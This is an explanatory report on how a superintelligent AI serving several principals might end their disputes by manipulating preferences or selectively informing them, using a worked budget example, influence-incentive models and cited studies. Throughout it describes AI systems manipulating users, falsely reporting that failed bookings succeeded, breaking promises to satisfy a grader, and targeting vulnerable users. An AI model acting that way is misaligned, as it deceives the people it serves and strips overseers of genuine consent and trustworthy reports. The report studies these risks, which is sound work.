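# When a Superintelligent Servant Ends Its Commanders' Disputes by Changing What They Want

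## One servant, several commanders, and the ways a dispute can end

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on AI safety mostly ask whether people could keep such a system obedient. Even if they could, a problem would remain when several people give the orders and want different things.

In this report, the servant is the system, and its commanders are the people or bodies with authority to give it orders (usually called "principals" in technical papers). Suppose the servant is allowed to act only when all its commanders agree. Its builders might well choose this rule because it stops any one commander from turning the servant against the others. The drawback is deadlock, where the servant is not allowed to act because its commanders disagree.

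A servant can end a deadlock by finding a plan that suits what its commanders already want. It can also persuade them, manipulate them or choose what each of them hears until they all want the same plan. Either way, the commanders give a unanimous order, so anyone judging whether that order is genuine needs to know how they came to agree.

The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI, including a well-known picture of such a servant, the "enslaved god". As Conn (2017) summarised it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, humans confine a superintelligent AI and use it to produce unimaginable technology and wealth, for good or ill depending on who controls it. Tegmark (2018), in the talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, worried that so much power might corrupt the controllers, and that the machine might outsmart them and break out. Neither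 worry covers a disagreement among decent controllers whose machine stays confined.

AI assistants shared by whole teams already face a modest version of this situation. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models. In one task, a model received instructions from people of different rank and had to decide which to follow, then carry those out. Nearly all the models did worse when the instructions conflicted; GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, for example, fell from 94.2% to 86.8%. In a task about scheduling meetings, an older model, Llama-3-70B, declared a consensus although one participant had explicitly reported a conflict. These are failures of competence that a superintelligent servant would presumably avoid. It would not need to declare a false consensus because it could get its commanders to agree.

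### Ada, Ben and the budget

In this example, two commanders, Ada and Ben, share a yearly budget of 100 units. Ada wants to spend 80 units on settling other planets, and Ben wants to spend 20. The rest goes to projects on Earth. If they decide to spend *d* units on settlement, each commander's satisfaction is 100 minus the difference between *d* and the amount that commander wanted, so Ada's is 100 − |*d* − 80| and Ben's is 100 − |*d* − 20|. If they deadlock, both have a satisfaction of 0.

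| Units spent on settlement | Ada | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| 50 | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 80 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Deadlock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ada and Ben both prefer any decision to deadlock, so there are many plans that each could accept, but they have no way to choose among them. Between 20 and 80, Ben loses every point that Ada gains, and the total stays at 140. No figure can fully satisfy both while their ideals stay the same.

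### Endings that leave the commanders' wants alone

**A new option.** In *Constructive Conflict*, the management theorist Mary Parker Follett (1925) recalled sitting in a small room in the Harvard Library where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where no one was sitting. Neither gave anything up, because the other reader had only wanted more air and Follett had only wanted to keep out of the north wind. Follett called this integration and contrasted it with domination, in which one side wins, and compromise, in which each side gives up something. In the budget dispute, 80 or 20 would be domination and 50 would be a compromise.

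An integration for Ada and Ben has to be an option that isn't in the table. Perhaps Ada asks for 80 units because a self-sufficient colony needs 80. If the servant designs a launch system that reduces the need to 20, Ada gets her colony, Ben gets the amount he asked for, and both are fully satisfied by their own standards. This solution depends on a claim about what Ada wanted all along. Follett held that people sometimes conceal their underlying motive and sometimes do not know it, which is a good reason both to look behind Ada's stated demand and to let her confirm the finding. A servant that tells her she only ever cared about the colony may be right, or it may be planting the idea.

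**A trade.** Ada and Ben gain nothing by taking turns, with 80 one year and 20 the next, because each averages 70 points, the same as with 50 every year. A useful trade needs a second issue that matters more to one of them than to the other. Suppose they also disagree about mining the deep ocean, and getting his way there is worth 60 points to Ben, while getting hers is worth only 10 to Ada. If they split the budget evenly and toss a coin over the ocean, Ada can expect 75 points and Ben 100. If Ada instead concedes the ocean in return for 70 units on settlement, she gets 90 and Ben gets 110, so both do better without either changing their mind.

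**A fair decision rule.** *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that answer to different people, starts from the case where nobody has the authority to decide. A dispute can then end by mutual agreement, by an arbitration policy the parties accepted beforehand, or by appeal to an agreed arbiter. The choice of rule takes some care. Yang and colleagues describe a shared assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum of its users' utilities, within limits on whose orders take precedence and who may see what. If Ada and Ben have equal weights, this rule doesn't settle their dispute, because the total is 140 everywhere between 20 and 80. If Ada has even slightly more weight, the answer jumps to 80.

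Splitting the difference gives a single answer, but it rewards exaggeration. If Ada claims to want 100, the midpoint moves from 50 to 60 and her true satisfaction rises from 70 to 80. Follett saw this in a Massachusetts wage dispute. Representatives of workers earning $8 or $9 a week demanded a minimum of $22.40, and the employers learned nothing about what the workers really thought they should have. A coin toss avoids this problem. Whatever the rule, the commanders should adopt it before anyone knows whom it will favour. That is harder when the servant is superintelligent, because it may be able to predict the result of almost any procedure it recommends.

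New options, trades and fair rules are genuine ways to end a dispute, subject to those cautions. Ada and Ben can accept the result without changing what they want.

### Endings that change the commanders

**Correcting a factual error.** Suppose Ben wants only 20 units for settlement because he believes one ship in three fails. The true figure is one in three hundred. The servant shows him the flight records, his ideal rises to 60, and he and Ada settle on 70, which gives each of them 90. Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with honest reasons and evidence that the person can examine and reject, so this case qualifies if Ben is free to do both. It would be odd to call the result a failure, since few people want to keep a preference that rests on a mistake.

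Still, this ending needs checking, because Ben may be unable to verify what a far more intelligent system shows him, and the servant may be choosing which mistakes to correct. For example, if Ada is underrating the colony's prospects, the truth would move her from 80 to 100 and widen the gap, so a servant that aims for agreement has a reason not to correct her.

**Changing what a commander values.** Suppose Ben has all the facts right but cares more about Earth. The servant talks with him every day for a year. It learns which stories move him and when he is tired or lonely, and it uses this knowledge until he also wants 80 units for settlement. The decision is 80, and both commanders score 100. The servant has engineered this agreement through manipulation, which is influence that gets around a person's judgment, often without the person noticing.

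But people also change their values for reasons they endorse. Ada might argue openly, over many months, that a species confined to one planet is fragile, and Ben might think it over and come to agree. His ideal again moves from 20 to 80, so we can't tell the two histories apart from the numbers alone. If the servant makes the open argument instead of Ada, the verdict depends on how it argued.

The servant might tell Ada about a launch failure and Ben about a rich find of ore on Mars. Both reports are true. Ada's ideal drops to 50, Ben's rises to 50, and they agree. If each had heard both reports, their ideals might not have changed. Such selective informing, in which the servant chooses which truth each commander hears in order to produce agreement, is plainly engineering as well.

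However, a difference in what the commanders know does not prove it. Shared assistants have legitimate secrets to keep, and Yang and colleagues point out that such an assistant may see more than any one of its users and must decide what to disclose to whom. The commanders also cannot safely rely on the servant's own account of its reasons. *Trilemma* (2026) had AI agents discuss how to divide up work on behalf of people whose preferences could not all be met, while a chairing agent kept pressing for concrete reasons. Some agents gave misleading justifications, and others held their position but declined to explain it. Each of those agents spoke for one person, so the parallel with a single shared servant is loose, but the conflict between confidentiality and candour is much the same.

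These cases show what the two main terms mean. A genuine resolution is an agreement that commanders reach through new options, trades, a fair decision rule, or information and reasons they can weigh for themselves. Engineered consent is an agreement that exists because the servant shaped what the commanders believe or want in order to get them to agree. The servant's aim is an important part of this definition, because an honest adviser who tells Ben the true failure rate also shapes his beliefs, and may be pleased if agreement follows. But the adviser would have told him the figure even if it had driven him further from Ada.

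### Why the failure is hard to see

Most AI failures leave somebody with a complaint, but this one does not. The servant disobeys no order. It waits, as the rule requires, until Ada and Ben agree, and then does what they both ask. If an investigator asks Ben whether he wants 80 units for settlement, he says yes and means it. He would have objected a year ago, but his preferences have changed. The political theorist Steven Lukes was concerned with this kind of absence of complaint when he wrote about power over preferences.

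The usual signs of a good settlement are also misleading here. Follett argued that only integration brings real stability, because people who compromise still want what they gave up, and the quarrel returns in another form. But once Ben has come to want 80, he will not reopen the quarrel either. Both commanders are fully satisfied and the peace lasts, as one would hope after a real integration. Records of decisions may not help much. *MPAC* sensibly calls for each party to be able to verify afterwards who decided what, and on what basis. But a log that begins with the vote would correctly show that Ada and Ben both chose 80, and would miss the earlier conversations in which the servant changed what Ben wanted.

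The requirement of agreement was meant to give each commander a veto, and a servant that can change what a commander wants has in effect taken that veto away. One might still question whether this outcome is a failure, since deadlock was worth nothing to anyone. By Ben's original ideal, a decision of 80 is worth 40, well short of the 70 he would have had from an even split, though people disagree about which version of Ben should count.

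### Manufactured and engineered consent

The worry is much older than AI. The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote about the "manufacture of consent" after the First World War, when governments had learned to manage opinion on a large scale. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he reported that France never published casualty lists during the war, and that Britain, the United States and Germany spread out the figures for a big battle over long periods so that the public never formed a single impression of the total. He thought that any official who controls access to the facts becomes to some degree a censor and a propagandist, and that shrewd leaders consult their subordinates just enough "to make them feel that they have freely willed the result".

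Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations trade, viewed the same practices more favourably. In *The Engineering of Consent*, Bernays (1947) used the title phrase to mean winning public support for ideas and programmes as an engineer would, by studying the situation closely and using methods grounded in science and experience. He called this "the very essence of the democratic process". Part of his defence was that, when crises are pressing, a leader often cannot wait for the public to reach even a general understanding. He admitted that demagogues could use the techniques just as successfully.

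Bernays liked to say that Lippmann had supplied the theory and he had supplied the practice. Jansen (2013), in *Semantic Tyranny*, argues that this reversed Lippmann's position, since Lippmann was attacking propaganda while Bernays was promoting it. That seems right about their purposes, though Lippmann was less absolute than the contrast suggests. He conceded that large groups in danger usually have to secure unity "without real consent", which is close to the excuse a servant might offer for ending a harmful deadlock.

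The servant differs from a public relations firm in ways that mostly make matters worse. Bernays pictured leaders competing for public goodwill, so that people would hear more than one persuader, and his methods relied on surveys of whole groups. Ada and Ben may have only one adviser, which can study each of them for years. The firm also has a client with a programme to promote, so an outsider has some idea where to look for bias. The servant may have no stake in whether the figure is 20, 50 or 80, because agreement on any of them frees it to act.

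## Why an obedient servant would change its commanders

A servant with no stake in the settlement budget can still have a reason to change what Ben wants if its objective depends on how satisfied the commanders are and it has some ability to affect what satisfies them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe such a case in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A woman with health problems asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and she goes back to her old diet. She ends up satisfied, although she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her original request.

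### A model of people who can change

Most methods of training AI systems treat a person's preferences as fixed. They usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the chances that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. The AI must find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that has the highest expected total score.

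Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ (theta), which covers whatever affects how the person evaluates events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. At step *t*, an action *a*ₜ moves the world from state *s*ₜ to *s*ₜ₊₁, and it may also move the person from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. Each θ has its own reward function *R*, so the person may score the same step differently before and after the change. Carroll and colleagues call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Because θ includes beliefs, the model covers both a servant that steers Ben with carefully chosen facts and one that changes his values.

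They then define an influence incentive by comparing each policy with doing nothing. A policy influences the person if θ evolves differently under it than it would if the AI were idle. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under that objective influences the person. This definition is strict, since an objective creates no such incentive if even one of its best policies doesn't influence the person. The definition concerns only the objective, so it doesn't assume that the AI enjoys influencing people or has any feelings about them.

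### Two ways to keep score

If a person's preferences change, the total score depends on which version of the person does the scoring. One option is to let the person judge each step at the time it happens. Over *n* steps, the AI then maximises the expected value of

Σ *R*(θₜ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed from *t* = 0 to *t* = *n* − 1.

Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. It has some appeal because the person living through a moment seems to be the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that count clicks as they arrive come close to using it.

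Another option is to let the person at the end judge everything that went before:

Σ *R*(θₙ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), summed over the same steps.

This is final reward, which relies on the idea that people judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback. Raters compare answers after reading them, when an answer may already have swayed them through flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of something awkward.

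To show what these objectives reward, they imagine a man whom an AI can expose to conspiracy theories. At each step, the AI either shows him this material or does nothing. At first he hates it and scores it at −100, but a single exposure turns him into a believer who scores every further exposure at +100. If the AI never shows it to him, the score stays at 0. The table gives the totals if the AI shows it to him at every step.

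| Steps | He judges each step at the time | He judges every step at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | +1,000 |

Under real-time reward, influence breaks even after two steps and is the best policy for any longer run. Under final reward, it is the best policy from the start, because the AI is judged only by the person it has turned into a believer. Carroll and colleagues describe this objective as a "carte blanche" for influence.

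They point out that the same numbers could fit a story in which the influence looks desirable, such as an AI helping someone to love a thing worth loving, so it isn't obvious that a believer's opinion shouldn't count. The mathematics can show that an objective rewards changing people, but not whether the change is bad. Scoring every step by the man's original preferences would subtract 100 for each exposure, though that standard has its own problems.

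### Long jobs and the horizon theorem

The conspiracy example depends on the number of steps, which Carroll and colleagues call the planning horizon. Their theorem concerns a simple class of cases with finitely many states and actions. The person has two possible reward functions, θ₀ at the start and θ₁ after one particular action by the AI. The change is permanent, and nothing in the process is random. Let *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited future, when the AI follows policy π from state *s* with a person in cognitive state θ. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive margin ε,

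*r̄*(π, *s*′, θ₁) − max *r̄*(π′, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε.

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*′ is the state just after the AI changes the person, and the maximum runs over every policy π′ that never makes the change. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the planning horizon is long enough.

Suppose the AI could keep the changed person happier, on average, than it could ever keep the unchanged one. If the job is long enough, every best plan includes the change, because the AI incurs the loss from influencing the person only once, however large it is, while the gain arrives at every later step.

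Making the AI plan only a short way ahead rules out some kinds of influence and makes others not worth the effort, but it can also hide the harm that influence does later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but slowly destroys a user's trust. A recommender that looks only one step ahead chooses it, even though it may not if it looked further ahead. Ada and Ben also presumably want a superintelligent servant for projects that take decades, so a very short horizon would make it much less useful to them.

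### The calculation for Ada and Ben

Carroll and colleagues model one person, though they expect the model to adapt easily to a group's combined preferences. The extension to Ada and Ben is an illustration that does not come from their paper. It assumes that the servant has two plans to choose from and maximises the sum of the two commanders' satisfaction.

In the first plan, the servant compromises on 50 units every year, for a total of 140 a year. In the second, it leaves the dispute deadlocked for a year, which is worth 0, and uses that year to move Ben's ideal from 20 to 80. From then on both commanders want 80 and get it, for a total of 200 a year. The table shows the running totals.

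| Years | Compromise at 50 | Change Ben, each year judged at the time | Change Ben, judged by his original wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 280 | 200 | 140 |
| 3 | 420 | 400 | 280 |
| 4 | 560 | 600 | 420 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 1,260 |

After *n* years, the compromise has produced 140*n* and the influence plan has produced 200(*n* − 1). The influence plan is ahead once 60*n* is more than 200, which first happens in the fourth year. Measured by Ben's original wishes, a decision of 80 is worth the same 140 a year as the compromise, so the servant gains nothing from changing Ben and never makes up for the lost year.

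The theorem applies here if Ben's change is permanent, since the long-run average is 200 with influence and 140 without it. If Ben were harder to change, influence would still come out ahead, but later. If changing him took three years of deadlock, influence would catch up after ten years and be ahead from then on. A superintelligent servant might need far less time. If it could change him in a month, influence would be ahead in the fourth month.

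The example favors the compromise in some ways. It assumes that Ada and Ben would accept 50 if the servant left them alone, but commanders in a real deadlock haven't agreed to anything. Compared with a lasting deadlock, influence is ahead from the second year. It is also ahead from the second year if the servant can talk to Ben in the evenings while the compromise is in effect, because then it doesn't lose a year.

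Under final reward, the servant could raise its score for years that have already passed. Suppose the commanders review its work once, at the end of ten years. The servant could keep the budget at 50 throughout and, shortly before the review, persuade both commanders that 50 was ideal. Every past year would then score 200 instead of 140.

The arithmetic also gives the servant no reason to change Ben rather than Ada. It could reach 200 by moving Ada down to 20, or by moving both of them to 50. The choice depends on who is easiest to move, so the commander who gives way may be the lonelier or more trusting one, which seems a poor basis for a space policy.

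A sceptic could reasonably object that the sum counts a manipulated Ben's satisfaction as equal to anyone else's. In practice, influence can also fail, wear off or be discovered, and a servant that took those risks seriously might need a longer job before influence was worthwhile. The first point challenges the objective itself, and the second changes when influence is the better choice. A servant that has this objective and expects to succeed still has an incentive to influence its commanders.

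### Mediators who want only peace

Political scientists have found a related problem with human mediators, in which the mediator changes what people believe about each other but not their basic wants. *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) models a dispute between a holder, who likes the present division of some good, and a challenger, who may or may not be willing to fight for a larger share. The holder does not know whether the challenger would fight. A mediator with imperfect information about this speaks to the holder. The holder then makes an offer, and the challenger accepts it or fights.

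Suppose the mediator doesn't care who gets what but suffers a loss if the two sides fight. Whatever she has learned, she does best to tell the holder that the challenger will fight. This worries the holder into offering more, which makes the challenger less likely to reject the offer.

Applying Kydd's formulas to his illustrative values shows how strong this motive is. Suppose the mediator has learned that the challenger is 60% likely to tolerate the present division. If she reports this honestly, the holder proposes to keep 50% of the good, and there is a 20% chance of conflict. If she claims to have learned the opposite and the holder believes her, he proposes to keep only about 42%, and the chance of conflict falls to about 3%. The lie makes peace more likely but leaves the holder worse off. Kydd writes that such a mediator faces "an insuperable incentive to lie".

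A holder who understands this will ignore the mediator's warnings, including the true ones. She is credible only if she shares the holder's interests to a fair extent, because she would then be willing to say that no concession was necessary. With the same illustrative values, and if conflict harms her as much as it harms the holder, she must care about the holder's share at least 0.78 times as much as the holder does.

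Kydd illustrates the point with two wars. In 1982 the American Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied that it would not. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain and would have had reason to give it even if it were false. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russian officials warned the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and this time Serbia gave way. Kydd acknowledges a rival account in which the invasion threat mattered little, so the second case is weaker evidence.

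A servant that needs its commanders to agree, and is indifferent between 20, 50 and 80, is in much the same position as Kydd's neutral mediator. Its neutrality may not be a reason to trust it, though people tend to think of neutrality that way. If the servant tells Ben that Ada will never go below 50, he should ask whether it would have said so even if it were untrue.

Ben's doubts would protect him only up to a point. Kydd's mediator can offer only her word, whereas the servant can show Ben real flight records that it has selected for their effect. Ben may also not know his servant's objective. And if the ships' true failure rate would have ended the dispute honestly, his distrust of the servant now gives him a good reason to disregard it.

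Repeated dealings might keep the servant honest. Kydd (2005), in *The Honest Broker*, studied disputes where each side fears that the other will exploit its cooperation. A mediator who cared only about promoting cooperation again had no credibility in a single round. Over repeated rounds, she could gain a reputation worth protecting, which gave her a reason to be honest. For the servant, this depends on the commanders sometimes discovering that it misled them, and once Ben has come to love space settlement, he may never check. In the same model, a mediator could also be credible in a single round if she preferred no deal to one in which one side exploited the other. A servant that prefers any agreement to deadlock does not meet that condition.

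The servant also can't count on ending a dispute by honestly carrying messages. *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) models a go-between who must learn about the dispute from the disputants themselves. Both have reason to lie to her, and in the model she can achieve nothing that they could not have achieved by talking directly. The result doesn't fully apply to a superintelligence, which has other sources of information and can invent new options. But if it ends a dispute that Ada and Ben could not end by talking, it did so by some means other than relaying their messages, and they have reason to ask what it did.

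### Whether an obedient servant wants anything

One objection is that all of this gives the servant a motive it need not have. Kydd's mediator wants peace, but on this view an obedient servant wants nothing of its own and only carries out orders. When Ada and Ben disagree, it has no valid order, so it waits.

A servant like that is conceivable, and it would have no incentive to influence its commanders, but builders could easily end up with something slightly different. *User maximization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI safety, considers an AI that maximises the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. If its calculation treats the instructions as fixed, the AI can raise that probability only by doing the job better. If the calculation treats them as something the AI's behaviour can affect, the AI can also raise the probability by getting the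 user to give easier instructions. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky likewise argues that, unless its designers prevent it, an AI that takes instructions will forecast more success in futures where those instructions are easier. For a servant with two commanders, the easiest instruction to follow is one that both of them give.

Commanders are also likely to give the servant a reason to change them. A deadlock over a budget is expensive and tiresome, and Ada and Ben might eventually tell the servant to "settle this between us". Because both gave the order, the servant is allowed to act on it, and obeying it means getting them to agree. A better launch system would satisfy the wording of the order, but so would changing what Ben wants. Ada and Ben surely meant the first, but a servant that pursues the literal result has no reason to prefer it.

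The rule requiring agreement can have a similar effect without any such order. Under this rule, the servant needs its commanders' consent for every project. If the builders judge the servant by how many projects it completes, or by how content its commanders are, training would reward whatever behaviour tended to produce that consent. This could happen even if the builders added the rule purely as a restraint.

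### What training has taught existing models

There is growing evidence that training can make AI models care about what earns a good score at the expense of what their developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores well, and in this work an automated program, called the grader, gives the scores.

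The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted to know whether a model would follow the grader when the grader disagreed with the people in charge. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished at all costs. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

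The version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened in a second test, which tempted the models to falsify regulatory reports. The researchers then tried trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models became more likely to side with the grader during training, while their preferences among other authorities changed much less.

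The rise was smaller and less certain on some tasks, and the model had no safety training, unlike the products people use. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, but they cite signs of something similar in newer systems. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and that interfering with the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

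This matters for the objection because "obedient" describes the servant the builders hoped to produce, which may not be the one they got. A servant that learned to please its grader would look obedient while the grader rewarded obedience. If the grader checks only that both commanders signed willingly, the servant learns to get willing signatures, which it can do by changing what the commanders want. A grader that could recognise engineered consent might train the servant not to engineer it, but such consent leaves very little evidence.

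Højmark's models adapted to their grader without trying to change it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. This is closer to the servant's situation, because the model was talking to the same users who scored it. In one setting, a user asked for help with a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool always failed. Admitting the failure tended to bring disapproval. The model learned either to say that the booking had succeeded or to try to get the user to withdraw the request by raising doubts about the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

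Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when only a few people are open to this sort of treatment. In a setting based on therapy, as few as 2% of the simulated users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A servant looking for the commander whose wants are easier to change would need the same skill, but would have only two people to study.

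The users in these experiments were other language models. The researchers built weaknesses into them and admit that one of the settings was unrealistic. The results therefore don't measure how often real people would be manipulated, but they show that a model can learn to manipulate its users without anyone asking it to. When the researchers let the models reason in private, they found some signs of deliberate strategy, but more often the reasoning was distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded. If a superintelligent servant reasoned the same way, it might describe manipulating Ben as helping him to grow, and a search for hostile intentions would find none.

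### Whether the answer is to stop all influence

Later writers mostly accept that people's preferences change and that AI changes them. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises training methods that rely on users' momentary satisfaction, because what people like at the time can be a poor guide to what benefits them later. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population whose values shift.

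*Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, so it should be governed responsibly. That seems right for a single user, who may have gone to a tutor or a therapist in order to change. Ada and Ben will also pick up some of their servant's outlook however carefully it behaves. But an influence incentive pushes the servant specifically towards changes that make the commanders easier to satisfy together, whether or not either of them benefits. With two commanders, one of them also loses, which need not happen when there is only one. When the servant moves Ben to 80, Ada gets exactly the budget she wanted, and Ben votes for it.

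## Choosing which version of a commander's preferences to judge by

Ben gave a budget of 80 a score of 40 points when he wanted 20, and he gives it 100 now that he wants 80. Both scores are sincere, so anyone judging the agreement has to choose which version of Ben's preferences to judge it by. That version is the baseline.

### A record made before the servant speaks

The first task is to record each commander's position before the servant discusses the dispute with either of them. Ben can't reliably report his earlier position afterwards, because people often remember their old opinions as closer to their current ones than they were.

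Ben should write down his reasons, the facts he relies on and how he ranks the alternatives, because the figure of 20 alone would be of little use. Suppose he writes that he wants only 20 because one ship in three fails. If he later moves to 60 after flight records show that fewer ships fail, his stated reason explains the change. If he moves to 80 while every reason he listed still stands, somebody should find out why.

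Ben could also note which kinds of persuasion he would welcome and which he would object to. The commanders should keep all this from the servant, since it could use a list of what would change Ben's mind as a guide to changing it. Secrecy offers only limited protection, because a superintelligence that has worked with Ben for years could probably guess most of the list and may already have shaped the opinions he writes down. With a long-serving adviser, the best available starting point may be what Ben wanted the day before the dispute.

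### Ben's preferences before the dispute

The simplest baseline is the record of what Ben wanted at the start. A servant judged by those preferences has no direct reason to change what he wants later.

But the commander's original preferences may be bad. Carroll and colleagues also consider a version of their conspiracy example in which the man, Bob, is already a believer when the AI learns his preferences. An AI that maximises his satisfaction by those preferences will keep feeding him conspiracy theories. If Bob recovered, the AI would do best to convert him again, because his new wish to be left alone wouldn't count. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob for his preferences again every year may not help, since an AI that has kept him a believer will get the same answer.

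This baseline would also lock in Ben's mistake about the ships. After the servant corrects it, he and Ada settle on 70, which would have been worth only 50 to him when he believed that one ship in three fails. He would have preferred the even split then, so this baseline counts an honest correction as a loss.

Judging by old preferences also doesn't fully protect against influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man most wants to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Similarly, if Ben's record included a strong wish to stop quarrelling with Ada, the easiest way to grant it might be to change his mind about space.

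### Ben's preferences now

The present Ben has a strong claim to be heard. He will have to live with the budget, and he may know things he didn't know a year ago. Adults are normally free to change their minds, even if their earlier selves would have objected.

But Ben's approval may result from the influence that the judge is trying to assess. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), Lukes distinguished three ways of exercising power. People can win an open decision, keep an issue from coming up for decision, or shape what others want so that no conflict arises. He thought the third was the most insidious because it leaves people with no grievance to act on.

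Lukes drew on a study of air pollution by the political scientist Matthew Crenson, *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had about equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay to U.S. Steel, which had built Gary and dominated it, while several companies shared East Chicago. U.S. Steel hardly had to oppose a law in public, because its reputation for power kept people from raising the matter. Lukes added that the people of Gary would surely rather not be poisoned, other things being equal, whether or not they ever said so.

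Critics have long objected that nobody can say what other people's real interests are. Perhaps the residents of Gary weighed the smoke against their jobs at the mill and accepted it. An outsider who claims to know better can overrule anyone by calling them deluded. Gary is also weak evidence that a company changed what people wanted, since residents may have hated the smoke but thought complaining was hopeless. Lukes placed the case on the border between keeping an issue off the agenda and shaping what people want.

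The objection applies to Ben too. If a judge says that Ben's real interest is 20, Ben can fairly ask what makes the judge an authority on him. But Ben's satisfaction with 80 still can't settle the question.

### Ben's preferences if the servant had stayed silent

Crenson showed that something unusual had happened in Gary by comparing it with a similar city that lacked a single dominant company. This did not require a theory of real interests. The equivalent comparison for Ben is with the person he would have become if the servant had stayed silent.

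Carroll and colleagues give this idea a formal definition. As before, θₜ is the person's cognitive state at step *t*. Over *n* steps, the natural evolution of their preferences is the probability distribution

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁ | idle),

where "idle" means that the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution.

The definition uses probabilities because people's preferences also change for reasons unrelated to the AI. A judge would score a budget under each set of preferences Ben might have had, then weight each score by how likely those preferences were. For example, suppose that without the servant there was a 60% chance that Ben would still want 20 and a 40% chance that Ada would have persuaded him to want 50. A budget of 80 then scores 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52 points, and an even split scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 100 = 82.

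This baseline lets Ben change his mind, so it avoids some of the lock-in. But the natural outcome isn't always good. Without the servant, Ben might have kept believing that one ship in three fails, and a servant that corrected him would get no credit for it. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding an AI to alter the natural evolution of preferences at all, but in most of their examples this left inaction as the AI's only option.

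A harder problem is that the definition compares an active servant with an idle one, but Ada and Ben's servant can influence them even when idle. Ben knows it is there, so if he asks it about the ships and it doesn't answer, he will draw some conclusion from its silence. The deadlock also continues while the servant is idle, and months of deadlock may wear him down until he accepts almost anything. It is also unclear how far back the comparison should start, since the servant may have been designing the ships and advising Ada for a decade. Carroll and colleagues admit that doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence in cases where defining it is especially hard.

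Someone also has to estimate what Ben would have wanted if the servant had not changed his preferences. Crenson could compare Gary with East Chicago, and an experimenter can use a control group, but there is no comparable second Ben. The servant would probably be the best at making this estimate, but it has an interest in the answer.

To avoid choosing among versions of a person, Carroll and colleagues call a policy unambiguously desirable if the person would rate it at least as highly as leaving the AI idle under every set of preferences they could come to have. They worry that this test is too strict, because doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. For Ada and Ben, it may be too lenient. If the servant stays idle, they remain deadlocked. The original Ben and the manipulated one both prefer a budget of 80 to deadlock, so a year of manipulation passes. If the judge compared the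 manipulation with an even split instead, the original Ben would object to it, but he would also object to the honest correction.

### Ben's preferences after ideal reflection

Perhaps the judge should ask what Ben would want if he were better informed and had thought harder. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who knows that the diamond is in box B does not help Fred by handing him box A. Ben's mistake about the ships is similar, and this baseline counts correcting it as a gain.

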